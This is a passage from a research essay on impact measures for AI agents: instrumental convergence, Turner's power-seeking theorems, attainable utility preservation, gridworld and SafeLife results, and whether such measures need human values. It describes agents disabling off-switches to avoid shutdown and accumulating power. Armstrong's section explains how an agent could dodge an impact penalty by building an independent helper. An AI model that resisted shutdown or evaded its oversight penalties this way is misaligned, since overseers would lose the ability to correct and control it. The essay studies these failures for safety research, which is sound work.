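In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some things raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis and discusses five such things: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, reasoning better, having better technology, and having more resources. For example, an agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent is still running then,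 so it has a reason to stay switched on even if it places no value on its own survival.

An agent with a modest goal can still have reason to gain more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but an agent that maximises its chance of success will continue as long as it has nothing better to do. Bostrom also notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that extra resources may not be worth acquiring for an agent that lacks the technology to use them or faces equally powerful rivals. His argument is strongest for a superintelligent agent with no serious competitors.

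Even though the robot returned the key, it may not have been safe for the robot to have it. A bank manager whose cashier took the vault keys home every night would still worry after finding the vault full. An agent that can return power can usually keep it instead, and if it does, a measurement at the end may come too late. Armstrong and Levinstein shared this concern and wanted to detect an AI that was gaining control before it made sweeping changes.

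### Two kinds of commitment

Alexander Turner, who developed the main measure for this view, asks how an action changes the set of outcomes that an agent could still bring about. Some actions, such as breaking the pane, use up time, materials or a good position and leave fewer outcomes attainable than doing nothing would. Others, such as taking the key, make more outcomes attainable. Making one paperclip uses a little wire and leaves almost every other outcome attainable, while turning the whole planet into paperclips leaves almost none.

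Turner argues that any action that changes an agent's prospects for its own goal, compared with doing nothing, also changes its prospects for at least one other goal. A measure that covered every goal would therefore detect any action that helps the agent. However, a practical measure can only include a sample of goals, and it may leave out the ones affected.

He also proposed a *catastrophic convergence conjecture*: if an agent's goal does not match human interests, the best plan for achieving it tends to be catastrophic because it involves seeking power. If this is true, an agent with a badly chosen goal could do only limited damage as long as it gained no power. Turner put the probability of the conjecture at 70%. He acknowledged that some goals may lead to catastrophe without the agent seeking power. For example, a robot whose goal is to burn down the building may already have the match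 it needs.

### What the power-seeking theorems show

In 2021, Turner and four co-authors put part of this argument into mathematical form. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out their definition and criticises the conclusions they draw from it. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the greatest total discounted reward that the agent could collect from s onwards, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns only the future. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

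According to the main theorem, if the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most ways of distributing the rewards among the states. According to a second theorem, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice.

As a simple example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or go to any one of 99 other states and stay there. If each state has a random reward and the agent is very patient, each of the 100 states is equally likely to be the best. Switching off leads to only one of them, so it is the best choice in just 1% of cases.

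Thorstad replies that three claims need separate arguments: that power helps with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorems show at most that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and his co-authors conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

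Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions, since designers don't choose them at random. Suppose someone can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts would make helping her a poor choice, but that is no reason to expect a person with even moderate moral understanding to attack her. He adds that agents clever enough to overpower humanity would probably think in more complex ways than these models allow.

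In another objection, he replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 9,900 states and the rest of the world has 99, then by the same calculation the agent goes to Dreamland in 99% of cases. A sophisticated agent might realise that the Dreamland states are much alike and treat them much as it would treat a single shutdown state, but then counting states doesn't help us much to predict what it will do. If the agent does go to Dreamland, its designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

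These objections seem right if the theorems are meant as evidence that catastrophe is likely. In the example with 100 states, the result depends entirely on the random rewards, which don't show whether real designers are likely to miss a safe goal. But the objections are weaker against using power as a measure of impact. We can justify limiting an agent's power without assuming that most agents have bad goals, just as a bank restricts access to its vault without assuming that most cashiers are thieves. We only need to believe that an agent with a bad goal would usually have to gain power before it could do very great harm.

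### Measuring changes in ability

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned the idea into a penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which serve only to measure its abilities and need not include the goal that the designer really has in mind. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the penalty as an average:

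penalty(s, a) = average over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward for auxiliary goal i that the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward falls by λ times the penalty, where λ sets how cautious the agent should be.

For the robot, let each of the four states be an auxiliary goal, and let the attainable utilities be the same reachabilities as before, with γ = 0.9. If the robot does nothing, it stays at the start.

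| Auxiliary goal | From the start | With the door open | Change | With the pane broken | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, pane whole | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Door open, pane whole | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Door closed, pane broken | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Door open, pane broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | 0.095 | | 0.5225 |

Relative reachability, which counts only losses, gave 0.0475 for the door and 0.475 for the pane. The new figures are higher because they also include gains. For example, once the pane is broken, the robot is closer to any goal that requires a broken pane. Such gains are harmless here, and counting them makes the broken pane's score only 5.5 times the open door's, instead of ten times.

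The master key example shows why gains may be worth counting. Suppose the caretaker has left the key on the desk and will lock it away in a minute. Each of the robot's four auxiliary goals is in a different locked room. The robot's attainable utility for each goal is 0.5 without the key, since someone may or may not let the robot in, and 0.9 with the key.

| What we measure | Calculation | Result |
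|---|---|---|
| Losses only, while the robot has the key | max(0.5 − 0.9, 0) for each goal | 0 |
| Absolute change, while the robot has the key | \|0.9 − 0.5\| for each goal | 0.4 |
| Absolute change, after the robot has returned the key | \|0.5 − 0.5\| for each goal | 0 |

So the penalty has to include gains, and it has to apply while the robot has the key. The choice of comparison also matters. The formula compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so the robot loses 0.4 for taking the key, nothing for keeping it, and another 0.4 for giving it back, because giving it back lowers all four attainable utilities. (These figures are before multiplying by λ.) The rule was meant to limit power, but it gives the robot a reason to keep the key. Turner regards it as an advantage that no later action can reduce the total penalty, since the agent then gains nothing by undoing the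 results of its task, but in this case we want the robot to undo its action by returning the key.

The formula can also miss a gain that was already within reach. If the key always hung beside the robot, the best plan for each goal would start by taking it. The attainable utilities would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 even before the robot took the key, and taking it would raise them by only 0.09.

Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness in an example with an off-switch. Suppose the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. At γ = 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250 points. But the penalty for disabling the switch at the first step is only 1, because the agent could have waited and disabled it at the second. They correct this by having the agent predict what happens if it takes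 the action and then does nothing for several steps, and compare this with doing nothing throughout.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues would penalize an agent for becoming more capable because people must also be able to correct it. If an agent expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch lets it achieve more for almost every goal. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage this.

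Turner gives an example with three auxiliary goals, each of which is to stand on a different square. The agent expects a 95% chance that a person will switch it off, so if it does nothing, it has a 5% chance of being able to reach each goal. Disabling the switch raises each attainable utility by 0.95, so the penalty is 0.95. If the agent switches itself off instead, it gives up the 5% chance, so the penalty is 0.05. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from resisting shutdown much more strongly than from causing it.

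The main objection is that many gains in ability are harmless or even desirable. A robot can do more after it charges its battery, learns the layout of the building or clears a blocked corridor, and the formula penalizes it each time. The formula also treats removing a switch that a supervisor installed the same as removing an obstacle that happens to stop the robot, if both add the same amount to its abilities. To tell them apart, the agent would need information about why the switch is there.

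### The tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five small gridworlds. Each was built to test for one particular side effect:

- pushing a crate into a corner for good
- bumping into a person who is walking back and forth
- disabling an off-switch
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back to break
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

In the off-switch grid, the agent cannot reach its goal without disabling the switch, so it passes by leaving the switch alone and not finishing the task. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps. The researchers used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, rather than goals related to these side effects. The full version of the agent had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. A simpler version had no model and learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes.

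| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, full version | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, but counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, learned without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

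The first two rows give the clearest evidence for this view. The two agents differ only in whether they count gains, and only the one that counts them leaves the off-switch alone. Relative reachability's other failure is offsetting. The agent puts the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted.

The random goals also worked better than one might expect, since five were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that most goals depend on the same abilities, so an action that hinders one goal often hinders many.

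But the learned version failed the off-switch test at the normal setting because it looked only one step ahead. It left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it would not finish the other tasks. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the penalty is at its maximum because the agent can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The net reward for success is then 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. The protection against power-seeking therefore depended on a perfect model of the world, which an agent can have in a grid world but not in a real setting such as an office.

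### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test from Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. It earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that are worth no points, and a careless agent destroys many of them.

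To score the side effects, the program runs a second copy of the level without the agent for the same number of steps. Small differences can grow quickly, so it continues both copies for 1,000 more steps and maps how often each square contains a green cell, rather than comparing only the two final grids. The score is the least amount of "moving" needed to turn one map into the other. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, and moving it five squares counts as about 0.76. The value approaches 1 for long distances, and adding or removing a cell counts as 1. If the agent disturbs nothing and the level has no random elements, the score is 0.

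Turner and colleagues trained the agent in three stages instead of using dozens of random goals. SafeLife has billions of states, so such goals would take far too long to learn.

1. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary goal.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could pursue this goal from different situations.
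3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent learned its real task with the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

On most tasks, they trained agents on four sets of eight random levels, with five runs per set. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
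| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns near sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% |

The procedure for the last two tasks differed slightly. The agents trained for an extra million steps on the task with more green cells, and practised on the easiest levels before the task with random cells.

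An agent with a simpler penalty, which counted every cell that differed from the start, caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the fourth task, where cells change on their own, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

Surprisingly, a single auxiliary goal reduced side effects even though nobody chose it for its meaning. Turner and colleagues suspect this happened because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to achieve. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than the gridworld results had led them to expect, and they did not know why. The method was also sensitive to λ, as the agent became more cautious at a final value of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on. In further tests, side effects tended to increase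 with the number of training levels but stayed below those of the agent without a penalty.

These results don't show whether the penalty limits power. The SafeLife score compares the final patterns with those that would have formed without the agent, so an agent could gain a great deal of power during the episode without affecting its score, provided the green cells were in place afterwards. SafeLife includes levels that test whether an agent can tell lasting effects from temporary ones, by making it choose between disturbing random patterns that grow back and regular patterns that don't. Turner and colleagues' four tasks did not include this test.

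The experiments are also several years old, and their agents were small networks that learned a single game from scratch. The experiments show that the penalty can be learned outside tiny grids, but they are weak evidence about the general-purpose AI agents companies have built since.

Turner's early account of the method assumed that a reward function specifies a trained system's goals. He now regards this assumption as a serious misunderstanding of how AI works. He argues that in many cases reward determines how strongly each experience changes the network during training, and that the resulting system need not have reward as its goal. This objection applies less to the full gridworld agent, because it computes the penalty directly when it chooses an action. In SafeLife, the penalty only affected the network during training. The agent disturbed fewer green cells, but that doesn't show that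 it would avoid gaining power in a situation unlike those in training.

### A helper with the power the agent lacks

The penalty measures what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent may be able to avoid it by building a helper. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows how this could work in a gridworld.

The agent's task is to get a robot, either itself or another, onto a blue button. The one auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, and the agent is penalized whenever it could do so sooner than from its starting position. A short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so with a strong penalty the agent takes a long detour instead.

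But the agent can also assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby. It programs the second robot to take the short corridor, attaches the robot's legs last, and stays where it is. The second robot passes next to the red button, but the agent itself has not moved any closer to the button, so there is no penalty.

The trick works only if the helper does not take orders. If the agent could shout "go south", it could have the red button pressed within one turn, and the penalty would rise. Similarly, if our robot gives the master key to an obedient helper, the robot's own attainable utilities rise from 0.5 to 0.9 and the penalty is 0.4. If the helper instead has fixed instructions and ignores the robot, the robot's attainable utilities stay at 0.5 and the penalty is 0. The second arrangement is more dangerous because not even the robot can stop the helper.

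What the helper can do without a penalty depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the helper still cannot press the red button without a penalty, because the agent could then achieve that goal just by waiting. The helper can have the power to press the button as long as it never uses it. If the penalty instead compares each action with doing nothing from that moment, this limit disappears. The agent programs the helper to wait for two turns, so that switching it on has no immediate effect on the agent's abilities. The agent then does nothing for the rest of the episode, which never carries a penalty, and the helper can do anything.

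The loophole applies to gains in power but not to losses. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, and a penalty for losses applies. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine attainable utility preservation much more than relative reachability, which was only meant to prevent losses. A penalty for both gains and losses is harder to avoid, because the agent must keep its ability unchanged. Armstrong compares the agent's way of avoiding it to carrying little cash but keeping a bank card. He argues that a capable agent could manage this in general, but his worked examples involve a few squares and one auxiliary goal.

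The designer could count the helper's abilities as well, but would then need a definition of a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could serve the same purpose. The boulder cannot turn because of its momentum and the helper cannot turn because of its program, and it is hard to find a general rule that counts only one of them. Banning helpers would not be enough either, because an agent that made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

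A commenter on the post compares the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase. The answer depends on the son's age and much else, so the commenter expects a robust measure to need detailed knowledge of the agent's surroundings. Turner replies that responsibility is a red herring and that simple measures already work in complex environments. If he means the SafeLife results, they do not answer Armstrong's argument, because those agents were far from able to design a helper.

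Turner also has a more promising idea, which is to penalise an agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal instead of a set of auxiliary goals. He thinks it 65% likely that this is the better choice for superhuman systems. In Armstrong's example, a helper that presses the red button raises the penalty because the agent can achieve the red goal by waiting. By the same reasoning, a helper that carries out the agent's own task should raise a penalty based on that task. Basing the penalty on the agent's own goal closes the loophole in this example, but a capable agent might find others.

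### Harm that requires no new power

Attainable utility preservation uses the agent's abilities as an approximation of ours. Turner chose this because human abilities are much harder to measure. The approximation is reasonable when a machine breaks, because neither the agent nor anyone else can use it. It is much less reasonable when a robot causes a power cut that traps a person in a lift. The person can do almost nothing during the power cut, but the robot can still do nearly everything it could before.

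In the earlier example (with γ = 0.99), counting gains as well as losses raises the total penalty for the hour-long power cut from about 0.3β to only about 0.6β, compared with about 50β for the broken pane.

A defender can say that the measure is meant to prevent catastrophes and that other rules should deal with smaller harms. That is reasonable, but it means the measure can't be relied on to stop the robot from leaving someone stuck in a lift for an hour. Adding an auxiliary goal such as "nobody is stuck in the lift" would hardly help. Attainable utility depends on what the robot could do if it pursued that goal, and the robot could restore the power within a minute. The attainable utility for the new goal would therefore fall only from 1 to 0.99, even if the robot left the power off for the whole hour.

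## The view that the line depends on human values

Every measure so far leaves the designer a choice, such as which variables to read, how different to count a new pane from the old one, or which goals to use when testing an agent's abilities. On the fourth view, a better formula would not remove these choices, because whether an effect counts as undone, or even as large, depends on what people care about. An impact measure therefore has to include some information about human values.

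### The bucket beside the pool

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) argues for this view with a thought experiment. A robot's fastest route to its destination is through a shallow pool, and on that route it kicks a bucket of water into the pool. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's.

If people only want a bucketful of water, the robot can undo the kick by dipping the bucket into the pool. If someone had balanced the water's salts for an industrial process, restoring them takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died, no other water can replace it.

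The effect on a penalty can be large. Suppose each step takes a minute, γ is 0.99, refilling the bucket takes one minute and restoring the salts takes 100 minutes. The same kick then has three different values of unreachability, which is 1 minus the reachability of the starting state.

| What has to be the same again | Reachability of the start | Unreachability |
|---|---|---|
| The quantity of water | 0.99 | 0.01 |
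| The balance of salts | 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 | 0.63 |
| The molecules | 0 | 1 |

Armstrong's argument has four premises:

1. In full detail, almost every act is irreversible. Even a robot that closes the door behind it has rearranged the air in the corridor for good.
2. So when people call an effect undone, they mean that the world is back in a state similar enough to the earlier one.
3. Which states are similar enough depends on what people care about.
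4. An agent can't avoid the question by refusing every act that would be a huge, irreversible loss by some possible standard, because it would then do nothing at all.

A usable measure of reversibility must therefore contain some human preferences. Armstrong draws the same conclusion about low impact in general. Only human preferences distinguish the cases where the robot must leave the bucket alone from those where it may kick the bucket and those where it should.

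In a post from earlier the same year, *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, Armstrong supports the last premise by comparing two acts, starting a nuclear war and turning on a yellow light in a room. The light seems to have the lower impact, but we can define a goal by which the war does, if a yellow light in that room counts as an immense disaster and nothing else matters. An agent that had to keep its impact low for every possible goal could do neither.

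A commenter objected that people often solve problems even when no method works in every conceivable case, and that a capable AI would probably not consider the yellow-light goal reasonable. Armstrong agreed that the goal is unreasonable, but replied that we then need at least a partial definition of "reasonable", which he had been asking for.

In a later discussion with Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggested that when all its options look doubtful, an AI should do nothing by default and ask its supervisor. This weakens the fourth premise, at least for work that can wait. The approach still depends on human judgement, which the supervisor supplies. Someone also has to decide what counts as doubtful, or the robot will ask about trivial effects, such as those on the air in the corridor.

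### Attempts to do without human judgement

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Michael Cohen points out that most goals don't depend on which atoms are in the bucket. If an agent needs the water for something, losing it sets the agent back by roughly the effort needed to replace it. A penalty based on many goals should therefore be higher for a mixture that is hard to recreate, without any information about human preferences. Cohen adds that he is very unsure whether attainable utility preservation works this way.

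Suppose that of a hundred auxiliary goals, ninety need any bucketful of water, nine need the salts that are in the bucket now, and one needs the exact molecules. With the figures from the table, kicking over the carefully balanced water gives an average penalty of (90 × 0.01 + 9 × 0.63 + 1 × 1) / 100, or about 0.076. If the bucket holds ordinary pool water, refilling it also restores the salts, and the penalty is only about 0.02. Cohen's reply works for these two buckets. But if the husband's bath water has the same salts as the pool, its penalty is also about 0.02, because none of the goals reflects anyone's attachment to it.

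The result also depends on how the designer samples the goals. If each goal assigns random rewards to states described down to the last molecule, nearly all the goals depend on molecules. Krakovna has raised this worry about random goals in the real world, where most of the variation in reward would come from the positions of air molecules. A coarser description would avoid the problem, but one that is too coarse might omit whether the air contains a poisonous gas.

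Donald Hobson, another commenter, proposes judging differences by their predictable consequences. Suppose someone will later pour the bucket into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are wrong. The two kinds of water look alike now, but they lead to very different futures. If someone will pour it into the pool anyway, the difference soon disappears.

Hobson gives the robot an hour to act and imagines a second hour in which it could try to reverse the act. Hobson counts the act as reversible if the robot could bring every good descriptive quantity close to the value it would have had if the robot had done nothing. A quantity is good if it remains useful for prediction. For a shaken box of sand, the total mass and average speed are good quantities, while a scrambled code computed from one atom's position is not.

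He also suggests a simpler rule, that the robot should not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. Under this rule, it could shuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, regardless of what the new order leads to. It could also move about freely, because any movement is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one. But it could not twitch its elbow in a way it had calculated would cause a hurricane. The rule is a promising answer to the problem that every act changes the weather.

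Hobson's proposal does not help with the bath water, though. Losing the water has no large physical consequences, and a bakery uses far more energy every morning. Armstrong makes a related point about similarity. If any liquid will do, we can replace the water with purple-tinted alcohol, but for the widowed spouse any change to it is irreversible. No physical quantity fits both standards. Hobson calls his proposal a rough sketch and says he would not be surprised if nothing of this kind worked.

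Turner agrees that it is very hard to work out from the state of the world what it means for people to be minimally affected, but says that attainable utility preservation does not try to. In realistic settings, it would use goals defined on the agent's observations, so it does not require a judgment about molecules, and literal reversibility matters little. Its purpose is to stop the agent from taking power away from people, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. On this view, little is lost if the robot walks around a bucket that it could have kicked.

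Armstrong accepted this for the bucket, but replied that an agent that never risks a huge loss by any standard can't act at all. He then added the fourth premise to his post.

Turner's later work gives a better answer by distinguishing effects that matter only to someone with particular goals from effects that matter to agents with almost any goal. Losing the bath water is the first kind of effect, and losing control of the planet to an AI is the second. A measure of the second kind needs much less information about what particular people want, but it gives the bath water no special protection.

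### What Armstrong and Krakovna agree on

Krakovna thinks the talk of molecules distracts from Armstrong's main point, which she puts as a dilemma. If an impact measure uses information about human preferences, its designer already agrees with Armstrong. If it doesn't, it can give the same penalty for a bucket that someone treasures and one that nobody wants. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner called it very cogent but said a deeper disagreement remained about what an impact measure needs to do.

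Krakovna sees two ways to include the missing information. One is to adjust the weight of the whole penalty. If the robot has to put out a fire at the far end of the pool, the designer sets a low weight so that the robot will kick the bucket. Armstrong agrees that this represents how much the bucket matters compared with the task. But the lower weight also applies to everything else on the way to the fire, including any panes of glass.

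A single weight also can't correct a penalty that ranks two plans in the wrong order. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for each kilogram of waste. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kilograms of toxic waste and another releases 30 kilograms of oxygen, and both earn a reward of 100. With a weight of λ, the toxic reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the oxygen reaction, which is harmless, scores 100 − 30λ. The toxic reaction scores higher than the harmless one at every positive λ, and once λ passes 10, standing idle scores higher than both.

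Krakovna also suggests weighting each state or goal separately, as she and her colleagues had proposed for relative reachability. She adds that a measure may use human preferences as long as it needs less information about them than an AI would need to learn human values in general. Armstrong replies that in that case they fully agree. In his view, low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what low impact is.

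*Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* gives an example of such agreement. People of all political and moral persuasions would tell a robot not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about the convection currents in the room. This is a good reason to think the task is easier than specifying everything people want. However, the argument fits vases better than the bath water in Armstrong's own example, which matters because one person is attached to it. To protect the bath water, the robot needs to know about that person, or at least to ask before emptying somebody's bucket.

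### Reading preferences from the surroundings

Krakovna suggested that an agent could infer the weights from how the world is already arranged. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) had developed a method for this in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They observe that people have usually lived and worked in a place before a robot arrives, so the state of the place reflects what those people want. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. Since the carpet is spotless, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

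The method looks for the preferences that make the observed state most probable:

θ* = the θ that maximises P(s₀ given θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the world, and θ is a list of weights showing how much a person likes or dislikes each feature of it, such as the number of broken vases. To calculate the probability, the algorithm adds up all the ways a person with those preferences could have brought the world to s₀. It assumes that people choose almost at random when their options are about equally good, and nearly always choose the best option when it is much better than the others.

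A simplified version with the glass pane shows the reasoning. Suppose people have walked down the corridor ten times, and each walk had a 50% chance of breaking the pane if they don't care about it, or a 5% chance if they do. The chance that the pane is still whole is then 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if they don't care, and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, if they do. A whole pane is therefore about 600 times as probable if people care. But if nobody has ever walked there, the pane would be whole in either case, so the robot learns nothing about whether people care.

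Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small gridworlds. They tuned a weight for each agent except the one without a penalty.

| Test | No penalty | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vase on the shortest route | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| A moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | fail | fail | pass | pass |
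| Apples to harvest, with no reward for doing so | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| A train that needs a battery, with a reward for running it | pass | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | pass |
| The same train, with no reward for running it | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| A vase far from where the person had walked | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The agent penalized for any change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery tests, both penalties counted putting a battery in the train as a side effect. The method of Shah and colleagues inferred from a missing battery and a running train that the person wanted the train to run. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, because either preference would leave almost the same evidence.

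In the last test, the agent with inferred preferences broke the vase. It knew where the person had started and that the person's path had not led past the vase, so it could not infer whether the person cared about the vase, just as an unvisited corridor gives no evidence about the pane. The failure depends on knowing the starting point. If the agent considers many possible starting points, some of them lead past the vase. The bath water could cause the same difficulty, because a bucket left untouched for months may be a keepsake or may have been forgotten.

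These results show that an agent can learn some preferences without asking anyone and then bring about wanted effects that general penalties discourage, but the agent in these experiments still relied on the designer's judgement. Shah and colleagues wrote the list of features by hand and gave the algorithm a complete account of how each gridworld works. By listing broken vases and leaving out air molecules, they told the agent which differences could matter. They call these assumptions unrealistic and hope that later work can relax them.

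### Pink cars

An agent need not keep every lasting effect of its task small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, imagines telling an AI to paint all cars pink with as little other effect as possible. The instruction clearly allows for people being astonished when they notice their cars. But it isn't meant to allow the AI to paint the cars with microscopic machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is pink.

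If the penalty covers all consequences, the AI has a reason to stop people from noticing their cars, which is a case of offsetting. If the designer exempts everything that follows from the finished paintwork, the exemption also covers the copying machines. We could exempt only acceptable consequences, but then we would have to say which ones are bad, which a general impact measure was meant to avoid.

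Yudkowsky considers drawing the line without relying on human values, by exempting the consequences that are typical of a task. For example, almost every way of painting a car pink leads its owner to notice, while very few lead to machines that overrun the neighbourhood. But typical consequences can be bad. When an AI shuts down a nuclear power plant, we want it to lean towards preventing any release of radioactivity, even if most ways of shutting down the plant would release some. He leaves open whether a better neutral criterion exists.

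A limit on unusual consequences would also discourage good ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that, while doing another job, finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. It should do so, but a neutral penalty would discourage it from interfering. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna discussed an AI that finds a cure for cancer, after which people live longer and do many things they otherwise wouldn't have. She thought that separating such benefits from side effects might require information about human preferences, and said she had no good answer.

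Impact measures may still have a more modest use despite this problem. Yudkowsky suggests that the designer could list the few further consequences that people want, then use the measure to sort the rest by size and show the large ones to the AI's operators. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask for feedback. The measure is then needed only to identify the effects worth asking about, and people decide which ones are acceptable. This seems sensible, though it still fails when an effect matters a great deal to someone but gets a low score, as the bath water did.

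### Whether impact measures save any work

In the same interview, Krakovna said that it is probably impossible to build an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values, and that independence isn't very important. If an AI has to learn human preferences before it can measure its impact, it might as well use them to choose its actions, and an impact measure may be unnecessary. Krakovna was not certain that an impact measure would be easier than learning values in general. She saw one advantage in keeping the impact part of the reward separate, which could make the whole reward easier for people to understand.

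When Turner asked in 2019 why other researchers were pessimistic about impact measures, several raised doubts of this kind. Filan argued that merely switching on an important computer changes the weather, when people meet and therefore which children are born. An impact measure could ignore such changes only if it used a description of the world much like the one people use when they judge it. He suspected that supplying this description would take about as much human input as learning values, though he called this an impression and not a settled belief. Another participant argued that splitting a problem in two helps only if the halves don't depend on each other. But he also thought the split might help here, because people may find it easier to say how different two situations are than which is better.

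Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, doubted that we will need a low-impact AI. He wanted AI systems to help people manage a world that may change ever faster. If that went wrong, he thought the world was more likely to drift off course over months or years than to end in a sudden catastrophe. In that case, the good outcomes may involve changes as large as the bad ones, so limiting the size of changes would not separate the two.

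Rohin Shah thinks Armstrong's conclusion is true but weak. In a later exchange, he pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a lot of information about human values, and that a designer would have to try hard to keep such information out of a more advanced system. He would like an AI to act like a well-motivated personal assistant, who knows some of what the employer wants and asks about the rest.

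A language model can easily explain why someone might keep a bucket of old bath water. This is the best reason to think that the need for human values is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2019. But knowing what people value does not by itself change how an agent behaves. Its designers still have to connect that knowledge to the penalty, or to the agent's goals, so that the agent acts on it even when ignoring it would earn more reward.

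### How much value information each view requires

Armstrong's argument shows that some value information is necessary, and the amount differs a good deal between the other three views.

| View | What someone has to specify |
|---|---|
| Only the final outcome counts | Which features of the final state matter, and which consequences of the task to exempt |
| What counts is whether an effect can be undone | How similar a restored state has to be, and how much each lost possibility matters |
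| Power gained on the way counts most | A set of goals, or a description of the world, that isn't dominated by trivial details |

The outcome-only view requires the most from the designer. It compares whole worlds, so the designer has to separate the wanted consequences of a task from all the others, as in the pink-car problem. If the designer also wants to count pain or fear that is over by the end, they have to specify those as well.

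The reversibility view needs a standard of similarity for each kind of thing the agent might disturb. For most things, a shared standard is enough, because nearly everyone would accept a refilled bucket and reject a smashed vase. For keepsakes, the agent has to learn what a particular person cares about.

The power view depends least on human values, provided the only aim is to prevent catastrophe. People who disagree about almost everything else still need to keep control of their surroundings to get what they want. Turner once suggested, with low confidence, that designers may have to choose two of three: an agent that can have large effects, a measure that needs no prescribed description of the world, and a measure that assumes little about human values. He thought attainable utility preservation could provide the last two, for an agent whose good effects are small.

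## When to measure, and against what

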